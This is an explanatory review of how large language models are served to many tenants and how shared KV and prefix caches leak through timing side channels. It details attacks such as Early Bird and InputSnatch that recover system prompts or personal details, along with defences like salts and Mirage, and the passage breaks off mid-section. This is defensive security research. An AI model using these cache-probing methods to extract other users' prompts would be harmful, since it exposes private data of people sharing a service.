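# Language model serving infrastructure as a place for safety controls and a target for attack

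## How a language model is served to many users at once

A trained large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. To answer requests, an operator needs software that loads the weights onto graphics processors (GPUs), receives each request, runs the model and returns its output. This software and the hardware it runs on make up the serving layer. GPUs are expensive, and a single request uses only a small part of a GPU's capacity, so operators run many customers' requests on the same machines at the same time. A customer who shares the serving layer with others is called a tenant.

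Sharing infrastructure among many users lowers costs. It also makes the serving layer a place where operators install safety controls, such as rate limits and content monitors, and a target for attackers who want to read other users' text or change what those users receive.

### The path of a request

A request from a company's support chatbot, for example, might contain a page of standing instructions and a customer's question. It first reaches a gateway, which handles identity, keys, quotas and forwarding. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for many model providers, checks that the request's key is valid and within its budget, then applies rate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. Most of these limits apply to a single tenant, but all tenants share the server-wide limit and depend on the same store of keys. LiteLLM also records spending, keeps logs and can filter requests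 and responses.

The router next decides which server or model answers the request. Cloudflare sells a gateway whose router looks at the content of a request and picks the most cost-effective model that can handle it. More often the choice is between identical copies of one model. In llm-d, an open-source system for running many copies, a proxy holds the request while a second component scores the servers by load, priority and cache contents. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* describes a gateway that reads the body of each request so it can send requests with shared context to the same copy. The widely used open-source engine vLLM has a simpler rule. According to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which is based on the code of August 2025, vLLM sends each request to the copy with the lowest score, where each waiting request counts four and each running request counts one.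 Under all of these rules, other tenants' requests help determine where a request is sent.

The request, now split into tokens (words or pieces of words), joins a waiting queue on the chosen server. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival by default. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, report that version 0.4.1 of SGLang, vLLM's main open-source rival, favoured requests whose opening was already in the cache. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that version 0.5.16 admitted requests in order of arrival. Under either policy, tenants share the queue and wait for one another.

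The model then works in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token. It then generates the rest one at a time during decode, with each step using the previous step's token as input. In both phases, the tenants share the GPU's arithmetic units, its memory and one copy of the weights.

The server turns each new token back into text and immediately streams it to the client, through the same network connections and often the same gateway. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) points out that the client can therefore measure both the time to first token and the gaps between later tokens. The time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output, mostly reflects queueing and prefill. The gaps between later tokens mostly reflect the speed of decode. Generation ends when the model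 emits an end marker or a stop phrase, or reaches a length limit, and the engine returns the request's memory to a shared pool.

### The KV cache and the reuse of prompts

Nearly all current language models use attention to relate each token to the ones before it. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Attention doesn't use later tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, and the engine can store them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the engine would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

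The cache is large. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, one token takes 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or 128 KiB, and a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes 512 MiB. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, the weights leave room for at most 15 such prompts. If 90% of every prompt is the same text and the engine stores it once, the limit rises to 139. Anwar and Keshvadi calculated both limits from the model's dimensions, and real engines fit somewhat fewer. Operators still have a clear incentive to store shared text once, and shared text is common. Anwar and Keshvadi cite measurements of agent and long-document workloads in which 85 to 97% of prompt tokens also occurred in at least one other request.

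Prefix caching reuses an earlier request's KV cache when a new request starts with the same tokens. The match has to begin at the first token because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

Suppose one user sends a contract of 1,024 tokens followed by a question. A few minutes later a second user sends the same contract with a different question. vLLM divides prompts into blocks of 16 tokens, so the contract fills 64 blocks. The engine files each block under a lookup key (no relation to the attention keys), which is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. The hash covers the block's own tokens and the lookup key of the block before:

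h₁ = H(tokens 1–16)
h₂ = H(h₁, tokens 17–32)
…
h₆₄ = H(h₆₃, tokens 1,009–1,024)

Because of the chain, h₆₄ identifies the whole contract, not just its last 16 tokens. For the second request, the engine computes the same 64 keys, finds them all in its table (a cache hit), skips 64 blocks of prefill and starts at token 1,025. In a cache miss, the engine finds no match and has to compute the start of the prompt. If the second copy of the contract differed in its twentieth token, only the first block would match, because the change alters h₂ and every key after it. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine reuses only full blocks, so a shared opening of 1,030 tokens would still save 64 blocks, but the engine would recompute the last six tokens. SGLang keeps its cache in a tree and matches token by token, which saves those six as well.

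A cache hit is easy to notice from outside. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a 2,119-token prompt on a seven-billion-parameter model running on one A100 GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine had to compute the prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when the prompt was already in the cache. This kind of difference is a side channel, which reveals information through timing, size or load rather than through the content of a response.

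The contract also stays in the cache after its request finishes. vLLM marks the request's blocks as free but keeps their contents until it needs the memory, then overwrites the least recently used blocks first. How long one tenant's text stays in the cache therefore depends on how much the other tenants send. Commercial services may promise a minimum time. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching gives a minimum of 30 minutes by default for GPT-5.6 and later models.

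The two users in the example could be strangers, because the lookup keys depend only on the tokens and an engine by default matches them regardless of who sent the request. vLLM accepts an optional cache salt, a value mixed into the first block's key and, through the chain, into all later keys, so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. OpenAI states that it never shares caches across organizations. It also advises customers who have users of their own to give each user a separate cache key, so that one user can't submit candidate prompts to find out what another has sent. The two obvious cases where strangers may still share a cache are engines that an organization runs itself without salts and services whose many users all go through one customer's account.

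Some gateways and applications cache finished responses instead of keys and values, and some of these caches match prompts by similar meaning rather than identical text. Addagada notes that a salt can't separate users in a cache that matches by meaning, because two similar questions stay similar whatever value the operator adds. The operator has to divide the index itself. The KV cache can also extend beyond one GPU. llm-d's *Architecture* includes an index of cached blocks across all servers, overflow storage in ordinary memory and on solid-state disks, and an arrangement in which one machine does the prefill and sends the KV cache to another for decode. This matters for security because data computed from a prompt may then cross a network or sit on a disk.

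### Many requests in one step

Decode makes poor use of a GPU when it serves one request, because each step reads all the weights from memory to produce one token. When requests are batched, one read of the weights produces a token for each of them. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports that decode throughput on one A100 GPU grew roughly in proportion to batch size. Prefill throughput barely increased, because a single prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

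Early engines started a group of requests together and admitted no new ones until the longest reply was finished. A research system called Orca instead scheduled work one model step at a time, so that requests could join and leave the batch between steps. This method, called continuous batching, meant that one long prompt entering the batch could freeze the output of every other request. Agrawal and colleagues recorded freezes of several seconds in the vLLM of the time. To prevent them, they capped the number of tokens in each step and cut long prompts into chunks to fit.

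Current engines use such a per-step token budget. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, replies in progress go first and waiting prompts fill what remains. With a budget of 2,048 tokens and 100 replies in progress, each taking one token, 1,948 tokens are left for prompts. A new prompt of 4,000 tokens at the head of the queue then needs three steps. If its first 1,024 tokens are in the cache, it needs only two, and the requests queued behind it can start sooner. Among ten engines, Sun and Xiao list fixed default budgets from 768 to 16,384 tokens.

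Within a step, the engine joins all the requests into one long sequence. Gordic explains that position numbers and attention masks, which block each token from using text it should not, keep each request to its own text. The separation between two tenants in the same batch therefore depends on the software setting these positions and masks correctly. The tenants also share the memory that holds the KV cache. When it fills up, vLLM can evict a running request and recompute it later, and that tenant's reply stalls until then.

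### Drafting ahead

Speculative decoding is another way to speed up decode. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one step, which takes little more time than producing a single token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method and a rule that leaves the target model's output distribution unchanged.

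Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gives to token x at some position, and p(x) the probability that the target model gives it. The engine goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

At the first rejection, the algorithm discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the target model without running that model again.

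An example with two possible words shows why this works. Suppose the draft model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the target model gives it 0.6. The engine keeps a drafted "yes" with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so "yes" comes out with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It always keeps a drafted "no" (0.2) and replaces every rejected "yes" (another 0.2) with "no", so "no" comes out with probability 0.4. Both results match the target model. In general, if the target model gives a word x probability p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), accepted drafts contribute min(p(x), q(x)) to the probability of x and replacements contribute the rest of p(x). A poor or even corrupted draft model can therefore slow generation, but it can't change the distribution of the output as long as the engine applies the rule correctly.

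If the engine accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, independently of the others, then k drafted tokens yield on average

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − a)

tokens per step. For a = 0.8 and k = 5 that is 3.69. Real text doesn't satisfy the assumption, since some passages are far easier to guess than others, and drafting takes time too. If one draft step costs a fraction c of a target step, the speed-up is the expression above divided by 1 + kc. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, ran vLLM with two drafted tokens, serving one request at a time, and measured medians of 2.37 to 2.60 tokens per check out of a possible three. By the formula, that corresponds to an acceptance rate of roughly 0.77 to 0.86. Throughput rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2. The number of tokens that come out of a step now depends on how predictable the text is, so the rhythm of the stream carries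 some information about its content.

### Why controls and attacks meet here

Every request and reply passes through this layer, so it is a natural place for safety controls. A gateway can refuse a request, count what an account has sent this hour or stop a reply halfway. Classifiers can read the text in both directions, and activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal state, can only run where the model runs. A control in the serving layer doesn't require retraining the model, and it may not require changing the engine either. For example, Yan and Zhang put their defence against cache timing attacks at the gateway, where it delays replies without slowing the GPU.

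The serving layer's position also makes it worth attacking. Prompts and outputs must be readable there, at least by the machine, and the worker processes load the full weights. Gateways hold every tenant's keys and budgets. A flaw in a shared engine or gateway may expose every customer's data, while a break-in to one customer's application exposes only that customer's. Ordinary tenants can also measure their own response times without breaking in.

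The possible damage falls into three groups. Leakage means someone learns about another party's prompts, outputs or account, or about the model's weights. Tampering means someone changes what another tenant receives, for example by altering cached data or getting a different model to answer. Loss of service means the serving layer delays, refuses or drops requests because of overload, a crash or a safety control that fires at the wrong moment.

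Distinguishing the groups is useful because their remedies differ. A cache salt stops one tenant from detecting another's cached text but does nothing against a flood of long prompts. Slowing the flood takes a rate limit, which won't catch a single request that hits the wrong cache entry. Some flaws belong to two groups. If two different texts produced the same hash, the engine could hand one tenant keys and values computed from another's prompt, which would corrupt the answer and might reveal part of that prompt. vLLM now defaults to SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which nobody has found such a pair. According to its documentation, the faster non-cryptographic option raises the risk in theory.

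### What each kind of evidence can show

Sun and Xiao prove limits on how well a shared cache can hide its hits. They assume that the duration of a step depends on the number and length of the requests in it, not on their content. This is reasonable for models that use all their weights on every token. The theorems don't cover mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network.

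Experimental results apply to the setup that was tested, including settings that nobody chose deliberately. Anwar and Keshvadi found that vLLM's median time to first token was up to 64 times SGLang's on the same GPU. SGLang split long prompts into chunks by default and vLLM did not. Matching that setting removed 30 to 67% of the latency gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the gap cannot be attributed to cache design alone. Newer versions of vLLM turn chunking on by default wherever possible. The setup can also differ within a paper, as in Addagada's, which measured the timing gap on real hardware but tested the proposed defence only in simulation.

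A measurement of a commercial service is reliable only for the day it was made, because operators change caching rules without changing the product's name. OpenAI's caching rules for GPT-5.6 differ from those for its earlier models in minimum length, lifetime and price. A case report, such as one about a break-in or an outage, proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory but provides little evidence of how often it does.

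Operators are often the only source of information about what runs inside a closed service, and they have a stake in what they report. Their claims are most credible when outsiders can check them. For example, OpenAI states that organizations do not share caches, and anyone with accounts in two organizations can test this by timing responses. Outsiders usually cannot check the error rate of an internal monitor or the number of accounts it has cut off.

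## Theory: can a shared cache hide who has used it?

Sun and Xiao show that delaying the response to a cache hit until it looks like a slow one doesn't stop tenants from detecting each other's cached text, because a hit also speeds up other requests. They also prove that if the provider completely hides whether text is cached, tenants within ordinary rate limits can't benefit from each other's cached text.

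### What it would mean to hide a hit

Sun and Xiao compare two scenarios. In the first, a victim tenant sends a secret text, such as a contract. In the second, the victim sends random text of the same length, and everything else stays the same. An attacker with a few ordinary accounts then sends a test request containing the contract, which hits the cache in the first scenario and misses it in the second. The cache is secure if everything the attacker can observe from then on looks the same in both.

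"Everything" includes the timing and content of all output sent to the attacker's accounts, along with usage figures, error codes and bills, for as long as the victim's text could stay in the cache. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of this record when the contract is in the cache, and P₀ the distribution when it is not. The leakage is the largest difference between the two:

ε = max |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|, taken over all sets A of possible records.

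If an attacker answers "cached" whenever the record falls in A, the probability of that answer is higher by P₁(A) − P₀(A) when the text is in the cache than when it is not. The leakage ε is therefore also the largest advantage any attacker can have.

The bound has to hold for every pattern of traffic, including an idle server, because an attacker can wait for a quiet moment. The provider's rate limits restrict the attacker, but the definition doesn't assume that the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person. The definition also requires that the victim's replies have a fixed length, and that the victim's later requests may depend on when replies arrive but not on what they contain. Otherwise the victim's behaviour could reveal the secret, even with separate caches.

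The definition covers only whether an attacker can tell if a known text is in the cache, but a system that meets it also limits how well an attacker can guess unknown text. Suppose the attacker knows the whole contract except for one block, which names one of four equally likely companies. If the system reads text only to look it up in the cache, the attacker's chance of picking the right company is at most 1/4 + 3/4 × 2ε. With ε = 0.01, that is 26.5%, barely better than the 25% chance from a blind guess.

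### Where the saved time goes

A cache hit also lets the requests queued behind it start sooner, because the engine never idles while work is waiting. If the hit covers 1,024 tokens, each of those requests starts earlier by the full time the engine would have taken to process those tokens.

Sun and Xiao measured this on an otherwise idle vLLM server running Llama-3.1-8B on one L40S GPU. When a test request hit 1,024 cached tokens, each of the 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker had sent these queued requests too, but they were unrelated to the secret text. Even if the operator had delayed the response to the test request by exactly enough to hide the cache hit, the timing of the queued requests would not have changed.

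Steps can also magnify the timing effect of a small cache hit. Sixteen tokens take almost no time to compute, and the test request's time to first token gave an advantage of only 0.07. But if a miss adds 16 tokens that don't fit in the current step, work queued behind them moves to the next step, and later requests finish a whole step later. In a test of this case, seven of the eight requests behind a 16-token hit finished 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier than after a miss, and timing those requests gave an advantage of 0.987.

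Two smaller effects remain even if an operator deals with the queue. A cache hit frees memory, so other tenants' text may stay in the cache longer. It can also leave the GPU briefly idle, and the next steps then run faster. Sun and Xiao don't claim their list is complete, so their definition covers all observations, not only the listed ones.

### How much an attacker could learn in practice

On a busy server, other tenants' requests add noise to absolute timings. The attack therefore counts the steps in which the attacker's own requests finish. This works as long as few other requests arrive during a short window around the test. Sun and Xiao tested the attack on one vLLM server while replaying a public trace of conversations from the Azure cloud. At up to half of the server's capacity, a single test showed whether a text of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens was in the cache with an advantage of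 0.98 to 1.00. A first run reached only 0.50 to 0.94 for 256-token texts because of a design fault, which they fixed before two further runs.

Under the same load, the time to first token of the test request gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for 1,024-token texts. Ordinary traffic had already masked most of the signal that delaying a response is meant to hide, but the signal in the queue was still almost perfect.

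The attack gets weaker at higher loads. At three quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and at nine tenths the server was overloaded. The attack weakened mainly because the cache had evicted the victim's text to make room for other data. A provider that guarantees a minimum storage time removes this accidental protection.

Several servers, larger models and other GPUs gave mixed results:

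| Setting | Text length in tokens | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, router prefers the one with cached text | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, same router | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers, same router | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two servers used in turn, one test | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four servers used in turn, one test | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
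| One H100 GPU | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Using the servers in turn hides who has used the cache by making the cache less useful. When an honest tenant sends the same text, the request also goes to the wrong server most of the time, and the tenant loses the speed-up. An attacker who tests every server still recovers much of the signal, with an advantage of 0.34 to 0.84.

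In a more realistic test, a victim asked questions of a program that looks up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles before answering. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had to identify which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

Even when an attacker's advantage is high, many of the positive answers can be wrong if few of the candidate texts are in the cache. At up to half of capacity, an attacker who answered "cached" only on a clear reading did so in 732 of 733 trials where the text was in the cache and in 1 of 782 where it was not. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.61% (at 95% confidence). If one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, an attacker who tests 10,000 candidates would find about 100 real hits and up to 60 false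 ones, so a positive answer would be right with probability at least 0.62. If only one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, this lower bound falls to 0.14.

These are cautious lower limits. The observed false-positive rate of 1 in 782 would give about 0.89 and 0.44. But behind an encrypting proxy, the false-positive rate rose to 2.5–2.9%. At that rate, if one candidate in 100 were in the cache, only about a quarter of positive answers would be right. The attack is therefore much better at confirming a well-founded suspicion than at searching through thousands of unlikely texts. A positive answer shows that someone used the text but does not identify that person. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, so it is unknown how well the attack would work against one.

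### What the usual defences leave open

Separate caches are the simplest defence. If every account has a different salt, no tenant can get a cache hit on another's text, and under the conditions above nothing leaks between accounts. But tenants lose all reuse of each other's text, including public instructions that thousands of them send.

Selective sharing is meant to separate only what is private. SafeKV, for example, keeps new text private until a detector clears it, and Addagada's design KVGov can let tenants share a common template and separate them once their requests depart from it. An attacker can still detect the use of whatever the tenants share. This matters when the choice of a public text is revealing. If a patient's question makes a program retrieve a public article about a rare disease, an attacker who detects a cache hit on the article learns something about the question.

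Other designs restrict accounts or cached text after they detect suspicious use. The attack described above needs only one test, so these restrictions come too late. They can also leak information. CacheSolidarity flags a block after another tenant first hits it and cuts later hits short, and Sun and Xiao could tell from these flags whether a text had been in the cache, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Attack traffic is also hard to recognize, because some honest customers send batches of long documents and ask for one-word answers, and an attacker can imitate everything about these requests except their content.

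Timing masks change when responses leave the server. Masking only the response to the test request leaves the requests behind it untouched, and even with a perfect mask the attacker kept an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. An operator can instead add a random delay to every response, but the delay has to be very long. Suppose the attacker compares two of its own requests, one ahead of the test request and one behind it, and a hit shifts the gap between them by s. If each response gets an independent, normally distributed delay with standard deviation σ, and the engine's own noise is negligible, the attacker can reach an advantage of

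2Φ(s / (2√2 σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of 156 milliseconds and a σ of 20 milliseconds, the value in brackets is 2.76 and the advantage is 0.994. Lowering it to 0.1 would take a σ of about 440 milliseconds. More requests on each side let the attacker average the noise away, and with eight on each side the required σ rises to 1.2 seconds.

The figure of 20 milliseconds comes from Addagada, who found it sufficient in a simulation where a hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50. Sun and Xiao added the same noise to recorded responses and found that it helped against small shifts. A 256-token hit that moved later requests by only 10 milliseconds became harder to detect, with an advantage of 0.67, but hits of 1,024 tokens or more kept an advantage of about 0.99. Random delays drawn from an exponential distribution reduced the advantage to 0.1 only when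 their average was 9 to 16 times the shift. This added an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response, far more than most cache hits save.

### Why a benefit is also a signal

These failures have a common cause. A tenant who benefits from someone else's cached text must notice the benefit somehow, for example as a faster response, and anything a tenant can notice is also information. Sun and Xiao turn this into a theorem. Let R be the range of the benefit, k the number of other accounts that send or hold a text, and ε the leakage allowed. A tenant's expected gain from those accounts' use of the text is then at most

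R × k × ε.

The proof treats the tenant who benefits from the cache as the observer. It replaces the shared text with random text in the requests of the k other accounts that hold it, one account at a time. By the definition of leakage, each replacement changes the distribution of what the tenant sees by at most ε, so all k replacements change it by at most kε. After the last one, the tenant has lost the whole benefit. The average of a quantity with range R can change by at most R times the change in distribution, so the benefit is at most kεR.

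For example, let the benefit be response time, capped at one second (R = 1 s). With ten other accounts and a leakage of 0.01, the tenant can gain at most 1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 seconds. If only one other account has the text, the limit is 0.01 seconds, well below the 68 milliseconds that a 1,024-token hit saved in the experiment. With 100 other accounts, the limit equals the one-second cap and so adds no further restriction.

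The theorem is thus most restrictive for texts that few accounts share, which are also the most likely to be private. For very popular texts, it allows a design with low but nonzero leakage. One candidate, borrowed from cloud storage, starts sharing a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. Sun and Xiao object that an attacker with enough accounts can push a text over the threshold alone.

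If the leakage must be zero, the gain is zero, however many accounts share the text. This result holds for any scheduler and regardless of what the provider knows about its customers, but only for tenants who stay within the rate limits assumed for the attacker. It is an open question whether a provider could pass the benefit on to larger customers while hiding it from everyone else.

### Complete hiding and its price

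A shared cache can in principle leak nothing if the provider keeps all the savings from sharing it. Sun and Xiao describe an engine that runs alongside a simulated copy of its own scheduler. The copy plans the same requests but treats every hit on another tenant's text as a miss. The real engine follows this plan step by step, skipping any computation it can reuse from the cache, then waits until the copy's step would have ended. Every output, rejection and bill goes out at the time set by the copy. Since the copy never checks for matches between tenants, its timetable is the same whether or not another tenant's text is in the cache.

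The proof covers a single server. It assumes that every step has a maximum duration fixed in advance and that results are released exactly on schedule. It also assumes that a request's output does not depend on which other requests are in the batch. This requires batch-invariant computation, which the tested version of vLLM lacks.

Releasing results exactly on time is difficult because a GPU runs faster after a pause. Sun and Xiao ran a small benchmark that released results at fixed deadlines. The attacker's advantage was 0.98 with no safety margin and 0.55 with a margin of 2%. At 5%, they detected no advantage. When they repeated the benchmark with a new calibration, they found an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57 at margins of 3, 5 and 7%, but not at 4%. The release timer ran late by an amount that depended on the preceding pause, and differences of about 10 microseconds were enough to reveal a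 cache hit.

Hiding hits also reduces the provider's capacity. The provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it must plan for the longest plausible time. It has to add this wait to every step that might contain a hit, because waiting only after real hits would reveal them. Sun and Xiao prove that designs that only insert pauses or hold back outputs can't avoid this loss on a server whose steps are full of prompt processing. A 1,024-token hit saves 68 milliseconds once, while the waits keep adding up. In their illustration, the waits cancel that saving after 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how precisely the provider can predict the length of a step. The remaining benefit is idle GPU time, so the design makes sense for an operator who wants to save electricity and has capacity to spare.

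### Separate caches for people who don't trust each other

Sun and Xiao therefore recommend one salt per trust domain, meaning a group whose members accept that they can learn about each other's cached text. vLLM's *Security* similarly recommends a secret salt for each user, or one for each group allowed to share a cache. The salt should be long and random, because anyone who guesses another tenant's salt can test what is in that tenant's cache.

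Salting by account isn't always enough, because a reseller may send thousands of customers' requests through one account, and the provider can't tell those customers apart. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways and found that none gave customers separate provider credentials by default. When customers shared a credential, one customer could detect another's cached text through every gateway, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found caches shared between accounts on OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, but not when customers used their own provider keys.

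A reseller can't simply open an account for every customer. Anthropic separates caches by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organization. OpenAI separates them by organization, and customers can't create additional organizations themselves. So the gateway, which identifies each customer, has to pass that information to the cache. Sun and colleagues propose that it compute a code from each customer's verified identity and a secret key. The code must accompany every cache lookup and write, including retries and requests that the gateway redirects to another provider. If the gateway can't ensure this, it should refuse the request.

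The study tested the idea with one gateway and OpenAI's service. Without the code, a second customer got a cache hit on the first customer's text in all three trials. With the code, the second customer never did, and the first could still reuse its own text. This is encouraging but not a guarantee, because OpenAI documented the field used in the test as a routing aid, not as a barrier between users. No provider in the study offered resellers an enforced way to divide the cache.

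Separating customers' caches costs less if only the private text is separated. Coding agents, for example, send thousands of tokens of identical public instructions before the user's own words. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from real conversations behind five such sets of instructions and calculated the cost at typical cache prices. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as full sharing. Sharing only the public instructions cost 1.7 to 2.5% more than full sharing, and no customer could get a cache hit on another's private text.

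Addagada estimates a similar speed benefit. For a prompt with 2,000 public and 119 private tokens, the first output token would arrive after 41.2 milliseconds, only about 8 milliseconds later than if the whole prompt were cached. vLLM would need an extra setting to specify where the salt begins. The operator also has to be sure that the public part contains no names, dates or retrieved documents that depend on the user. Even then, others can detect that someone is using a given set of public instructions.

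### Mirage: counting guesses

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, avoids separation altogether. It keeps one shared cache and is designed to stop attackers from reconstructing an unknown text piece by piece. Suppose every prompt in a medical service starts with the same instructions, followed by a patient's name. An attacker who knows the instructions must try many names, while an honest doctor usually asks about only a few. Mirage therefore counts how many different continuations a user sends after a sensitive opening.

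Each new continuation adds one point to a score, and exact repeats add nothing. The score shrinks by 0.5% per second. By default, the first new continuation passes at full speed, and a second one soon afterwards triggers a lockdown for that opening. The gateway then holds back every response until about 97% of recent cache misses would have started arriving, plus a margin. It delays the rest of the stream by the same amount so that the held tokens don't arrive in a burst. Each verified user has a separate score, while all anonymous users share one.

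The threat model allows the attacker to open several accounts, time every token it receives, push text out of the cache and know exactly how Mirage works. It excludes access to the server's internal state. Within this model, Yan and Zhang derive a minimum number of guesses. Let H be the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits, N the number of guesses that pass without delay, and δ the most that a delayed response can reveal. If each undelayed guess reveals at most one bit, near-certain recovery takes at least

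N + (H − N)/δ

guesses. They also show that δ ≤ (1 − q) + e + p. Here q is the share of misses that would meet the chosen release time, e is the error in estimating miss times, and p is the probability that even a hit arrives later than planned. With q = 0.97, the first term is 0.03.

The bound depends on three assumptions. Mirage must detect that the opening is sensitive and have it in lockdown, the times of the first tokens must be nearly the same for hits and misses, and the gaps between later tokens must add no information. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06 from a classifier that scored 0.53 at telling delayed hits from misses, where 0.5 is chance. For a ten-bit secret and one free guess, this gives at least 1 + 9/0.06 = 151 guesses.

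That estimate is optimistic because, as the paper acknowledges, a classifier gives only a lower bound on how much information leaks. Other classifiers in the paper, which used the timing of the whole stream, scored up to 0.63 on a 14-billion-parameter model. The same conversion gives a δ of 0.26 and lowers the minimum to about 36 guesses.

Mirage blocked three published attacks about as well as separate caches did. Yan and Zhang tested it in SGLang with 500 invented medical prompts and three models of 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. Without a defence, the most successful attack on each model recovered its target in 68 to 92% of cases. No attack succeeded in more than 0.4% of cases with Mirage, or more than 1% with separate caches.

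When 64 tenants shared one sensitive opening on a nearly full server, the first token took 611 milliseconds with Mirage, compared with 1,858 with separate caches and 542 without any defence. In a deliberately unfavourable test, where all users shared a single score, Mirage delayed 93% of honest requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Giving each user a separate score removed these delays in a simulation.

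The defence is weaker against patient attackers. After two quick guesses, the score takes 138 seconds to fall far enough to allow another guess without penalty. In an idealized test where the score returned to zero before each new candidate and the victim's text stayed in the cache, the attack succeeded in 76.5% of cases. Yan and Zhang consider this unrealistic because a busy server would overwrite the text during the waits. Their argument is less convincing for services, such as OpenAI's, that promise to keep cached text for a minimum time. Their own rule is that the score should fall slowly enough for the wait to outlast the cached text, so an operator making such a promise would need the score to fall much more slowly than it does by default.

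Sun and Xiao's table of published defences doesn't list Mirage, and neither paper measures how well Mirage protects against an attacker who watches the requests queued behind a cache hit. The two papers also have different goals. Yan and Zhang try to make long searches impractical and don't claim to hide what the first free guess reveals. One guess at a ten-digit number reveals almost nothing, but one is enough for an attacker who holds a leaked document and wants to know whether a competitor is using it. An operator can prevent this by allowing no free guesses, but honest users sending a sensitive opening for the first time then waited 417 milliseconds in the tests instead of 150.

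## Experiments on leakage through shared caches

In the same week of September 2024, two research groups told the developers of SGLang that its shared cache could reveal one user's prompts to another. By February 2025, researchers had published three attacks, known as Early Bird, InputSnatch and PromptPeek. In each, the attacker guesses a piece of unknown text, checks whether the guess hits the cache, and continues from each correct guess. The attacks differ in what the attacker must already know and in what counts as success.

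### Early Bird: recovering an application's instructions

In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked a chatbot they had built on SGLang 0.3.0 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The target was the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that an application places before every user's message. The attacker was an ordinary user on the same local network who could also send requests directly to SGLang. The attacker trained a small language model on a large collection of similar system prompts to guess the next token.

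SGLang matches cached text token by token, so even one correct token shortens prefill by roughly 0.45 milliseconds on this model. With one measurement per guess, the attack recognized 88% of hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits, an advantage of 0.78. With ten, it recognized 99% of hits and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits, an advantage of 0.987.

Song and colleagues report that the full attack recovered tokens with 89.0% accuracy and needed about 111 requests per recovered token. That accuracy is not the share of each prompt recovered, since the attack gave up on a prompt after 80 wrong guesses at the same position and usually got only the opening words. Even among the more successful half of 200 target prompts, it recovered an average of 11.6 tokens. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. The attack was limited by its ability to guess the next token, not by its ability to read the cache.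 It guessed with an eight-billion-parameter model trained for a few hours, so an attacker with a better model would get further.

To reduce leakage, Song and colleagues proposed sharing cached text only in larger units. In a simulation, raising the minimum unit from one token to four reduced the share of tokens an attacker recovered from 91.5% to 49.0% and more than doubled the requests needed per token.

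Larger units don't prevent leakage when the attacker already has the text. Song and colleagues also built a document summarizer on DeepSeek's commercial service that sent all users' requests through one developer account. The attacker had 200 candidate documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and tried to find out which ones the victim had uploaded. With one request per document, the attack was 89% accurate and had a false-positive rate of 5%. If the victim had uploaded one candidate in 100, about 15% of positive answers would be correct.

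### InputSnatch: filling in a known template

Zheng and colleagues' InputSnatch, from November 2024, targeted engines such as vLLM that match whole blocks of 16 tokens. Guessing 16 unknown tokens is impractical, since Addagada puts the number of combinations at about 10⁸³. But many applications insert a few personal details into a fixed template, so an attacker who knows the template only has to guess the details. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, or 10⁴ to 10⁶ if the attacker knows how the bank's numbers begin.

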